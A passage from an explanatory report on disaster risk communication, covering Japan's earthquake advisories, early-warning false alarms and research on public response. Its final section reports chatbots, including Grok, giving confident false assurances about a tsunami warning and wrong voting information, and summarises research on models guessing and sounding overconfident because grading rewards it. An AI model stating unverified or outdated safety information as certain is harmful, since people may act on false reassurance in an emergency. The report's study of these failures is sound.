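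A second survey three months later showed that, in the designated area, 68% of people who had already secured most of their furniture checked it again, but only 3.5% of those who had secured none did anything about it. Of people who already stored water for emergencies, 35% bought more, compared with 10% of those who had none stored. The advisory widened the gap between prepared and unprepared households. Its wording may be partly responsible, since the government had asked people to "reconfirm" their preparations, and more than half of them had no secured furniture to check.

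The effect on travel was much larger. Among 598 people with trips planned that week, 36% changed or canceled them. Yasumoto treats the difference between trips to prefectures in the designated area (38%) and trips elsewhere (32%) as negligible. For many of these people, canceling was probably not worth it. If a great earthquake has a 0.4% probability and would kill one in a hundred visitors to an exposed beach, and a life is valued at $1 million, the expected loss is $40 per visitor. Most people would pay more than that to keep a summer holiday. For a trip outside the area, the expected loss is close to zero. Yasumoto nevertheless considers canceling a natural response, because an earthquake could also leave travelers stranded.

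None of these surveys estimated the cost of the cancellations. Ohtani and Hayashi, in *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, call for such an estimate, since an advisory that changes little of what people do at home but leads many to cancel hotel stays may do more harm than good.

Ohtani and Hayashi also found that people greatly overestimated the danger. In July 2023, a year before the first advisory, they asked residents how likely a great earthquake would be in the week after an advisory. More than 60% answered 50% or higher, over a hundred times the official figure of one in several hundred. When they repeated the survey in late August 2024, asking what people had thought when they heard the news, the share had fallen to about 30%. Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that knowing the week had passed quietly affected people's memories. In a University of Tokyo survey taken during that week, about three-quarters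 of respondents in the designated area expected an earthquake of some size, which supports this suspicion. Officials and newspapers had been repeating the official figure from the start.

Surprisingly few people moved furniture such as bookcases, even though many expected an earthquake. About a quarter of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents did nothing, and only 5% slept in a safer part of the house, which is free. Ohtani and Hayashi blame the instructions, which warned of greater danger but also asked people to live normally, so people who did nothing could believe they had followed the advice. They suggest simply asking people to strengthen their preparations as far as daily life allows, and dropping "great earthquake" from the advisory's name because it sounds like a prediction.

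In its review, the government identified a similar problem but kept the advisory's name. It decided that the Cabinet Office and JMA should hold a joint press conference after each trigger, with charts comparing the week's risk and precautions with those in normal times. It also applied these changes to the Hokkaido-Sanriku system.

Yasumoto surveyed another 9,400 people just after the first Hokkaido-Sanriku advisory in December 2025. Only 59% had heard of it, probably because JMA issued it at two in the morning. Among those who had heard of it and lived in the advisory area, 28% checked their supplies and 16% checked their furniture, both somewhat more than in 2024. Only about 1% changed their travel or leisure plans. There was no holiday that week, and people in the northeast had just felt a strong earthquake and had lived through the 2011 earthquake, so the differences from 2024 may not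 be due to the new press conferences.

### What a fixed trigger gains and costs

Unlike at L'Aquila, the criteria and the requests to the public were in writing years before they were needed, so no official had to decide after the earthquake whether to alarm people or calm them. JMA issued each advisory within three hours of the earthquake. The advisories also did not claim, as De Bernardinis had, that there was no danger. In April 2026 officials gave the chance as 1%, said that the advisory was not a prediction and asked people to prepare anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Japan issues an advisory for northern coastal areas* (2026).

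People can easily mistake the end of an advisory for an all-clear, so officials have a prepared message for that too. The Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に伴う特別な注意の呼び掛けの期間の終了について* (2026), which closed the April advisory, said that a great earthquake was still possible. It also cited the magnitude 7.6 earthquake off Sanriku in December 1994, whose largest aftershock came ten days later and caused further damage.

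A fixed trigger determines only whether to issue the advisory. In 2024 local governments interpreted the advisory differently, and companies operating in several municipalities complained that they had struggled to follow all the interpretations.

The rule also produces no advisory for an earthquake outside its criteria, however strong the shaking. On 25 June 2026 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate shook parts of Aomori at "upper 6," the second-highest level on Japan's intensity scale and stronger than anything recorded in April. JMA issued no advisory because the earthquake did not meet the criteria, according to Adnkronos' *Powerful Quake Hits Northeastern Japan; 11 Injured* (2026). This may be because the rule uses moment magnitude, which can be lower than the magnitude JMA first announces. April's magnitude 7.7 earthquake had a moment magnitude of 7.4, and a similar difference would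 put June's at 6.9.

The danger does not rise suddenly at magnitude 7.0. In the Reasenberg-Jones model, lowering the first earthquake's magnitude by 0.1 reduces the chance of a magnitude 8 by only about a fifth. There were also reasons for concern unrelated to that earthquake's size. In *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Iwate Prefecture on June 25, 2026* (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2026), the government's earthquake committee described a series of large earthquakes in the region since November 2025 and slow slip that was probably still going on nearby. A panel with discretion could have taken these into account, although it could also have decided against an advisory that the rule required.

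People in the northeast still received a warning in June. The committee put the chance of another earthquake of similar size at 10 to 20% and advised about a week's caution where the shaking had been strong. Japan routinely gives this advice after any major earthquake. The special advisory concerns a much less likely event, with a probability of 1%, but it gets a bigger announcement because an earthquake of magnitude 8 or 9 could send a tsunami along hundreds of kilometers of coast. The government's review acknowledged that people may confuse the two messages.

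The most obvious drawback is repetition. JMA issued two Hokkaido-Sanriku advisories in the system's first four years. If that rate continued and each advisory had a 1.2% chance of being followed by a great earthquake, this would happen about once in 160 years. At the official base rate, a great earthquake strikes with no advisory in force about once in 20 years. These are rough figures from very few advisories, but they suggest that dozens of advisories will pass quietly for each one followed by a great earthquake, and that most great earthquakes will come without an advisory.

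Officials in Rikuzentakata, a city on the Sanriku coast, are already watching for signs that residents are getting used to the advisories. In June 2026 the city sent a questionnaire about the April advisory to 1,000 adults, and 47.2% replied. *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (Kanno, 2026) reports that 57.5% of respondents had known of the system before the advisory, 18.5 points more than in the city's survey after the December advisory. About a third had checked their emergency supplies and a quarter had stayed ready to flee, while 31% had done nothing. Yet 90% wanted the advisories to continue, and 83% thought the city should open a voluntary shelter during them, although only six people had used the shelter it opened on the first night of the April advisory.

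People who return an earthquake questionnaire are probably more interested in earthquakes than their neighbors, so the true share who did nothing may well be higher than 31%. The June earthquake also struck during the survey, which could have made some respondents favor advisories more than they had in April.

None of this yet shows that people are tiring of the advisories. The closest evidence comes from Ohtani and Hayashi's surveys. Whatever probability they were given, respondents were less willing after the 2024 advisory than a year earlier to take most precautions next time. But they were more willing to check their emergency bags, and in both years people said they would do far more than they actually did. The head of Rikuzentakata's disaster-prevention bureau expects people to get used to the advisories if the weeks keep passing without a large earthquake, but he doesn't yet know whether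 they will routinely check their supplies or do nothing.

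## Earthquake early warning and its false alarms

JMA took two to three hours to issue each of its week-long advisories, which gave its staff time to establish what had happened. Staff can't check an earthquake early warning first, because software has only seconds to determine whether to sound an alarm on millions of phones.

An unnecessary alert warns someone of a real earthquake that does not shake them hard enough to matter. An erroneous alert occurs when a system fault causes a warning for an earthquake that did not happen or was grossly overestimated. People call both false alarms, but fixing system faults does not prevent unnecessary alerts, which occur when the shaking from a real earthquake is weaker than expected. A missed alert occurs when damaging shaking arrives without a warning.

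### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 7 kilometers a second and are usually weak, and S waves, which travel at about 4 kilometers a second and do most of the damage. Instruments near the source detect the P waves and send their readings to a processing center. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, then uses a formula to predict the shaking in each district. If the predicted shaking exceeds a threshold, the system sends an alert.

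On 28 July 2026, Japan's system issued a public warning 3.8 seconds after first detecting a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto, according to JMA. If the nearest instrument was 14 kilometers from the source, the P waves reached it after 2 seconds, and the warning went out 5.8 seconds after the earthquake began. By then the S waves had traveled 23 kilometers. A town 100 kilometers away would have had 19 seconds before they arrived. The warning would have come too late for anyone within 23 kilometers, where the shaking is usually worst.

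The software also has to estimate the magnitude while the fault is still breaking. The magnitude 7.7 earthquake of 20 April 2026, which led to that month's advisory, looked like a 4.7 at first. JMA's second-by-second record (2026) shows the estimate reaching 6.0 nine seconds after detection and 6.2 after eleven. The public warning came after 19.8 seconds, according to JMA's monthly figures. By then the S waves had traveled about 100 kilometers, roughly the distance to the nearest coast.

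Since 2018 JMA has also used a method that takes the strong shaking instruments are already recording and predicts similar shaking nearby. Because this method does not estimate the earthquake's source, it avoids some errors, but it gives less notice.

The Japan Meteorological Agency sends the public a warning when it expects shaking of "lower 5" or more on its intensity scale. Factories, railways and phone apps can also receive what the agency calls forecasts, which it issues for much weaker shaking. In 2025 it issued 13 warnings and 923 forecasts.

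Nobody approves any of these messages. Scientists and officials make their decisions beforehand, when they choose the threshold and write the software's safeguards.

### Why a perfect system would still miss most damaging earthquakes

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how well early warning could work if it made no errors about the earthquake itself. Their hypothetical system has the final magnitude and full rupture length as soon as the earthquake begins, along with the typical shaking that such an earthquake causes at any distance.

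Actual shaking still differs from the typical value by about a factor of two, because earthquakes of the same magnitude radiate different amounts of energy and because the ground along the waves' path and under the building also affects the shaking. Minson and colleagues measured shaking as peak acceleration, in percent of gravity (%g). If the system predicts 10%g, there is about a two-thirds chance that the actual value falls between 5 and 20%g, and about a one-in-six chance that it exceeds 20%g.

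They simulated 10 million earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8, scattered at random around one user. The system sent an alert whenever the expected shaking exceeded the level that would do the user damage. Leaving out the many earthquakes that rightly caused no alert, the outcomes were:

| Damaging level | Missed alerts | Correct alerts | Unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%g (light shaking) | 44% | 42% | 14% |
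| 5%g | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| 10%g | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 20%g (very strong shaking) | 63% | 25% | 11% |

At 20%g, the perfect system catches only 28% of the damaging earthquakes. Simulations for San Francisco and Los Angeles with a detailed model of California's faults gave nearly the same result.

This happens because small earthquakes are so common. Only 0.051% of the simulated earthquakes, or about 5,100, were strong enough or close enough for the system to predict shaking of 20%g. Going by the percentages in the table, about 3,500 of those alerts were correct and 1,600 were unnecessary. The other 9,995,000 earthquakes caused no alert, and this was correct for more than 99.9% of them. But about 8,900 of them shook the user much harder than predicted, more than twice the number of correct alerts.

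The same is true at a single distance. An earthquake one magnitude unit smaller typically shakes a place about half as hard, but such earthquakes are ten times as common. So for each earthquake expected to cause exactly 20%g, ten are expected to cause 10%g. Each of those ten has a one-in-six chance of exceeding 20%g, so one or two of them will result in missed alerts. Even perfect magnitude measurements would not prevent these misses.

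Recent Japanese warnings fit this pattern. In July and August 2026 JMA issued five public warnings, and in four cases the shaking reached lower 5 somewhere. It also missed two earthquakes that shook the ground that hard. According to JMA, both were in Kumamoto, one of magnitude 4.2 in July and one of magnitude 4.7 in August, and the system had predicted shaking one level too low for each. Four out of six is a much better record than 28%, but the test was easier because JMA counts the strongest shaking anywhere in the country, whereas Minson and colleagues asked what happened to one user in one place.

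### How low to set the threshold

So far the system has alerted the user only when damaging shaking was more likely than not. The user could ask for alerts at a lower probability and accept that more of them will be unnecessary. Whether this is worthwhile depends on C and L, which here are the cost of acting on an alert and the loss that acting would prevent.

Let h be the share of damaging earthquakes that the system catches and u the share of alerts that turn out to be unnecessary. Each correct alert then comes with 1/(1 − u) alerts in all, and the user pays C for every one. In these terms, Minson and colleagues' formula for the share of preventable losses that early warning saves is

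saving = h × [1 − C / (L(1 − u))]

They illustrate a high C with a printer whose presses would jam in an earthquake. The jam costs $1,000 and stopping the presses costs $200, so L is 5 times C. For a person getting under a desk, which takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury, L could easily be 100 times C. With a damaging level of 20%g, the formula gives these savings:

| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are unnecessary | Saving if L = 100C | Saving if L = 5C |
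|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The person under the desk does best with the lowest threshold in the table, even though four out of five alerts are then unnecessary. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% catches three times as many damaging earthquakes, and the extra alerts are very little trouble for the person. The printer loses nearly all the benefit at 5%, because every unnecessary alert costs $200. This follows from the cost-loss rule, under which the person should act when the probability is above 1% and the printer when it is above 20%.

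Some users should not rely on early warning. Minson and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. Even a system that never missed an earthquake or sent an unnecessary alert would save the printer at most 80%, because stopping the presses costs $200 each time.

Alerts would also be rare enough to be less tiresome than "four out of five are unnecessary" suggests. At typical Californian rates, shaking above 20%g reaches a given place about once in 200 years, and a user with the 5% threshold would get an alert about once in 50 years. Users who want warning of light shaking would get alerts more often, but still only a few times a decade.

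The analysis leaves out errors about the earthquake's source and alerts that arrive too late, both of which make real systems worse than the perfect one. Late alerts also favor a low threshold, because Minson and colleagues found in earlier work that alerts for weak shaking are more likely to arrive in time. A more serious problem is that the analysis assumes the only harm from an unnecessary alert is the action the user takes. If the alert also makes people ignore the next one, the best threshold is higher than the table suggests.

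### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the early warning system that USGS runs for the western United States, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached people through the federal government's wireless emergency alerts, the MyShake app and their phones' operating systems.

USGS published its explanation 40 days later in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had read signals from five instruments near the California-Nevada border as a single earthquake. Three of the signals were false because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centers. A fourth instrument had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise.

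Instruments in cities often pick up noise, but it is seldom strong enough to cause concern, and ShakeAlert has safeguards meant to stop such signals from becoming alerts. Comparing several instruments is normally a good protection because independent faults rarely coincide, but it is much weaker when one broken link can produce three false readings at once. At Carson City, the five readings that seemed to agree came from only three separate problems.

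USGS said it was changing how the software recognizes false signals, but the changes were not complete in January. The revised software also has to be fast. Waiting for data from more instruments will reduce errors of this kind, but people near a real earthquake will lose seconds of warning. USGS did not say in its explanation how long it took to tell people the alert was false.

### Japan's magnitude 9.9

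At 12:38 p.m. on 16 October 2026 a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, about 160 kilometers underground. It was too far away to endanger anyone in Japan. Two minutes later JMA's system warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan of strong shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5.

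The system predicted shaking of up to 7, the top of the Japanese scale. The strongest shaking recorded was 1, in Hakodate, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). JMA canceled the warning after eight minutes. Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reports that the agency had never canceled a public warning before.

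The alarm sounded on millions of phones (CNA, *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert*, 2026), and trains stopped or ran late in parts of the country. Kim's *"열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소* (2026) reports that so many people went online at once that the social network X temporarily stopped showing posts and Yahoo's search became unreachable. Many people suspected hackers, but at a press conference that afternoon, where JMA apologized, an official said the staff who run the system had found no cyberattack.

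The warning did not reach phones on the network of Docomo, Japan's largest mobile carrier. Docomo said its equipment had misread data that differed from the usual kind, according to K-tai Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026). The failure spared Docomo's customers a false alarm, but in a real earthquake it would have left all of them without the alert.

JMA published its first account, *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), within hours. JMA said that the system had placed the source in the Kuril Islands and overestimated the magnitude, and that it was still looking for the cause. It gave a fuller explanation later that afternoon. Li and Chen (2026), in *错估震级9.9级 日本气象厅再开记者会解释*, report that the system had placed the source farther from Japan than it was. This seems to contradict the first account, since the Kuril Islands are closer to Japan than Kamchatka is.

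Both accounts are right, because the system had used two different source locations. TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026) describes a JMA map showing the locations of the real earthquake, the source used to calculate the magnitude and the source used to predict the shaking. The magnitude calculation assumed a very distant source. The farther away an earthquake is, the larger it must be to produce a given reading, so the weak waves arriving in Japan seemed to come from an enormous earthquake. JMA had also applied a formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan. The system then predicted the shaking in Japan as if this enormous earthquake had happened at the Kuril Islands.

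If the system had used the distant source for both steps, the mistakes should largely have canceled out. A very large earthquake very far away would have produced the weak shaking that instruments in Japan were recording, so there would have been no reason for a warning.

News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that JMA eventually identified two causes. A programming defect had allowed the two calculations to use different sources, and a mistake during an update had stopped the software from excluding distant sources from the magnitude calculation. K-tai Watch reported an emergency fix by the day after the alert, and JMA finished repairing both faults by 17 November.

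JMA's system had made a similar error four months earlier. On 8 June a magnitude 8.2 earthquake struck near the Philippines, and seven minutes later the system mistook its waves for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan. No instrument in Japan recorded shaking of level 1 or higher. The predicted shaking was too weak for a public warning, so only users of JMA's forecasts received the false forecast. JMA promised to look into better ways of recognizing distant earthquakes. The sources don't establish whether the same flaws in the system were involved, but both errors began with waves from an earthquake far outside the network.

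JMA had also dealt with impossible magnitudes before. In August 2009, abnormal readings from one instrument made a magnitude 4.1 earthquake off Chiba look much larger, and JMA apologized for a false public warning to Tokyo and the surrounding area. In August 2016, a power fault at another instrument in Chiba led to a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake when there was no earthquake. JMA said that by the end of that year its software would reject physically impossible readings and cap the magnitude, but ten years later a magnitude higher than any on record still reached the public.

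### Taking an alert back

An erroneous alert does most of its harm in the first minute, when people brake, dive under tables or stop machines. A correction cannot undo that, but it can let trains run again, end rumors and keep people from fleeing. A coastal resident who believed the alert of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands had good reason to run for high ground, because such an earthquake would have sent a huge tsunami toward Japan.

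Evidence against the October alert was available before the cancellation. Akiyama (2026), in *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報 千島列島 気象庁から取消通知（筆者は初めて見た）誤報か？*, describes hearing the alarm in Tokyo and then a loudspeaker announcing a great earthquake. He opened a public map of real-time instrument readings. A red circle marking the predicted waves was spreading across Japan, but the instruments it passed hardly changed color.

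Software could make the same comparison and withdraw the alert within a minute or two. But canceling an alert during a real earthquake could kill people who had started to protect themselves, so canceling needs stronger evidence than alerting does. The software would need readings of little or no shaking from working instruments near the supposed source. Missing readings would not be enough, because a great earthquake can also cut power and communications. Eight minutes is slow compared with a minute or two, but understandable for a first cancellation by staff who had to be sure.

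A correction also has to reach the people who received the alert. In 2016 JMA sent no cancellation for the magnitude 9.1 forecast. Phone apps had already passed it on to the public, and it affected some trains. JMA had found that more than four in ten people in the Tokyo area received such forecasts, even though single-instrument forecasts were meant mainly for uses such as stopping factory machines.

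In 2026 the cancellation rightly went to phones through the same channel as the warning, but it also came with a sound. Kim quotes one of several complaints from people who did not want a second alarm to tell them that the first was a mistake. Akiyama found that the prime minister's disaster account on X had posted the warning in seven parts, the first of which had about 4.7 million views by 1:25 p.m. JMA had issued the cancellation more than half an hour before then, but he could not find it on the account at that time.

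### Whether people stop responding

False alarms may make people ignore later warnings, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Officials in Japan already worry that week-long advisories will have this effect. Minson and colleagues suggest that unnecessary earthquake alerts might do the opposite by serving as drills, but they have no evidence for this and note the lack of solid research on what the public wants from early warning.

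Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more.

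Simmons and Sutter's study is the best evidence for a cry wolf effect because it uses deaths and injuries rather than opinions. But they did not observe what anyone did after a warning, and areas with many false alarms could also differ in some way that their adjustments missed.

Surveys published ten years later suggest otherwise. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they took shelter. People's guesses about that share were also unrelated to the true figure, and those who guessed higher were, if anything, more likely to say they took protective action.

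A false-alarm rate probably doesn't discourage people who don't know what it is. They might still react to one memorable false alarm, and people who say they take shelter don't always do it. Both studies can be right if false alarms make people a little slower to act without changing what they believe about warnings.

The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoided some of these problems by controlling the number of false alarms in an experiment. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Slightly reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Very high and very low shares both led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance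 and decisions, which suggests that people tolerate false alarms better when they can see how uncertain the advice was. A phone alert that arrives ten seconds before the shaking leaves little time to consider a probability, but people could learn beforehand that most alerts will be followed by weak shaking.

Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues surveyed 299 people after a Japanese early warning in June 2018 and 450 after another that July. *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* reports that most people stayed still and braced themselves mentally instead of taking cover. They still valued the warning because it kept the shaking from surprising them, so distrust may not be the main obstacle to effective earthquake alerts. If only a few people take cover, the physical benefit of early warning shrinks in proportion, however well officials choose the alert threshold.

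None of these studies compares unnecessary alerts with erroneous ones, and people may well judge them differently. After an unnecessary alert, officials can point to a real earthquake and explain that the shaking could have been stronger. There was no earthquake to point to after the Nevada alert. After the magnitude 9.9 alert, JMA had to explain why its system had overestimated an earthquake's magnitude by three units, equivalent to about 32,000 times the energy.

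## Chatbots answering the public about danger

On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. Authorities issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. People asked about it on X, where the chatbot Grok replies to anyone who tags it. Grok answered that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves," and added that "Hawaii is safe." The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the center kept the warning in force until after 10:30 p.m. and that the waves did not reach the islands until the evening. Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) also reports that Grok wrongly told users the alerts were off.

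De Bernardinis gave every television viewer in L'Aquila the same assurance that there was no danger, whereas Grok gave different users contradictory answers. Four minutes after falsely telling one user that the tsunami warning had been cancelled, it correctly told another that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Two neighbors could have asked the same question and received opposite answers, both stated as fact. The tsunami did no major damage, so the mistake may have hurt nobody, but anyone who returned to the shore because of it was relying on false information.

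There is less evidence against Google. Users complained that the AI summaries above its search results also gave wrong information about the warnings, and one user who added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear called it "dangerously wrong". A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly and now showed a dedicated alert for the topic. Grok replied to one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy," but X did not respond to the reporter's questions.

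Many people could encounter such errors in the next emergency. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten used them to search for information.

### Wrong answers about voting

Elections and tsunamis raise similar problems for chatbots, but elections have known dates, so researchers can plan tests around them. Voting rules differ from place to place and change over time, officials publish the right answers, and a voter who gets a wrong answer may find out too late.

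*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In a sample of October's answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead voters, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

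One in three of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If the sample held equal numbers of answers from each service, the other four services (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) averaged about 7%. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of these errors.

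For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), Washington Post reporters asked six chatbots to write guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to contain AI-written text, so a chatbot can mislead people even when it cites a source accurately.

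The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many answers as reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the United Kingdom. In an emergency, information can go out of date within minutes, and outdated answers are especially hard for a reader to catch because they were once correct and may come from a genuine page.

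### Why chatbots sound surer than they are

An error rate of 14% would matter less if chatbots sounded unsure when giving doubtful answers. But an AI system's expressed confidence, the certainty stated or implied in its answers, often has little to do with how often it is right. One reason is how developers train and grade large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares these models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

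Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a registration deadline right. Under ordinary exam grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to build a model that guesses. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would lose 1.8 points on average, and answering would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know". They think that adding a few separate tests for made-up answers would do little while the main rankings still reward guesses.

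Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the models in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on such ratings learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

Asking the chatbot for a number doesn't solve the problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases where it should have been uncertain and gave it three ways to express uncertainty. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence with a number. It tended to choose 5, the top of the scale, in almost any situation. These figures come from one model, and the newest models may do better, but the results are a good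 reason to distrust a chatbot that says it is 95% sure.

### Small probabilities in words

A chatbot that answers a question about danger has to convey both the chance of the event, such as a destructive earthquake this week, and the chance that its own answer is wrong. If it says the chance of the earthquake is 1 in 1,000, it could be almost certain that this is the official forecast, or it could be guessing.

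In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether nine language models could put a forecast into words. They gave each model a set of simulated probabilities for an event, such as a flood or a cancer, and asked it to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain." The model also had to choose a phrase for how uncertain the forecast was. A model lost marks if it used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one.

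The models usually chose the same phrase for a repeated forecast, but their phrases were often out of order, especially those for uncertainty. Giving the models the key statistics directly did not fix this, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words, not only reading the data. Most of the nine were small open models, but the test also included GPT-5.4, a large commercial one.

Earthquake risk is even harder, because the lowest probability in the test was centered on 5%. A model could use all seven phrases correctly and still call both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 "exceptionally unlikely." A resident would then hear the same words before a swarm and during it, even though the swarm had made the danger a hundred times greater.

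Vague wording is also a problem, because a chatbot and its user may attach quite different numbers to "a strong earthquake is possible." *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers, and the largest deviations were for "possible." Most models were consistent when they translated words into numbers and back, but a few did no better than chance. People also disagree about what such words mean.

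Chatbots may be less likely to give a frightened user a probability. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, which found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious.

### How people read a chatbot's confidence

A model may have useful information about its own reliability that its answers don't convey. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users normally don't see.

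The comparison used pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in about 75 to 78% of pairs. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer in only 59 to 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

A second experiment varied the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure," as they should. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they could better tell which answers were right.

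However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. This is less of a problem in an emergency, where someone who doubts the chatbot can look up the official warning. The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but readers' tendency to trust a long explanation has probably changed less.

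*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a larger benefit from hedging. Its 210 participants read exchanges in which one partner told another to place a puzzle piece, and judged from the reply whether the piece had gone in the right place. When the replies were generic, their ratings of correctness averaged 77.6 out of 100 and were almost identical for right and wrong placements. When the replies were hedged, the average fell to 56.1, and they rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones.

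A smaller group of 42 read replies the study calls "self-hedged." These sounded just as unsure, but right placements scored only 8.8 points higher than wrong ones. Doubtful wording helps readers only if it appears mainly in wrong answers.

Labels beneath an answer seem to have much weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Different groups saw different signs of reliability, such as a high- or low-confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a list of sources, while a control group saw none.

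On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers with signs of high confidence at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for answers with signs of low confidence. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as little. Before participants learned whether the answer was correct, they trusted the chatbot least when it gave a percentage. After they learned, the type of label no longer detectably affected their trust.

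Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the labels had so little effect. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In the experiment, people judged someone else's question from a screenshot, with nothing at stake. A resident who feels an earthquake may read a label more carefully or not at all.

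*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if its tone was warm rather than neutral, even though they had fact-checking tools available. A frightened person may want warmth from a chatbot, so a kindly worded false reassurance could be especially persuasive.

### A warning on every answer

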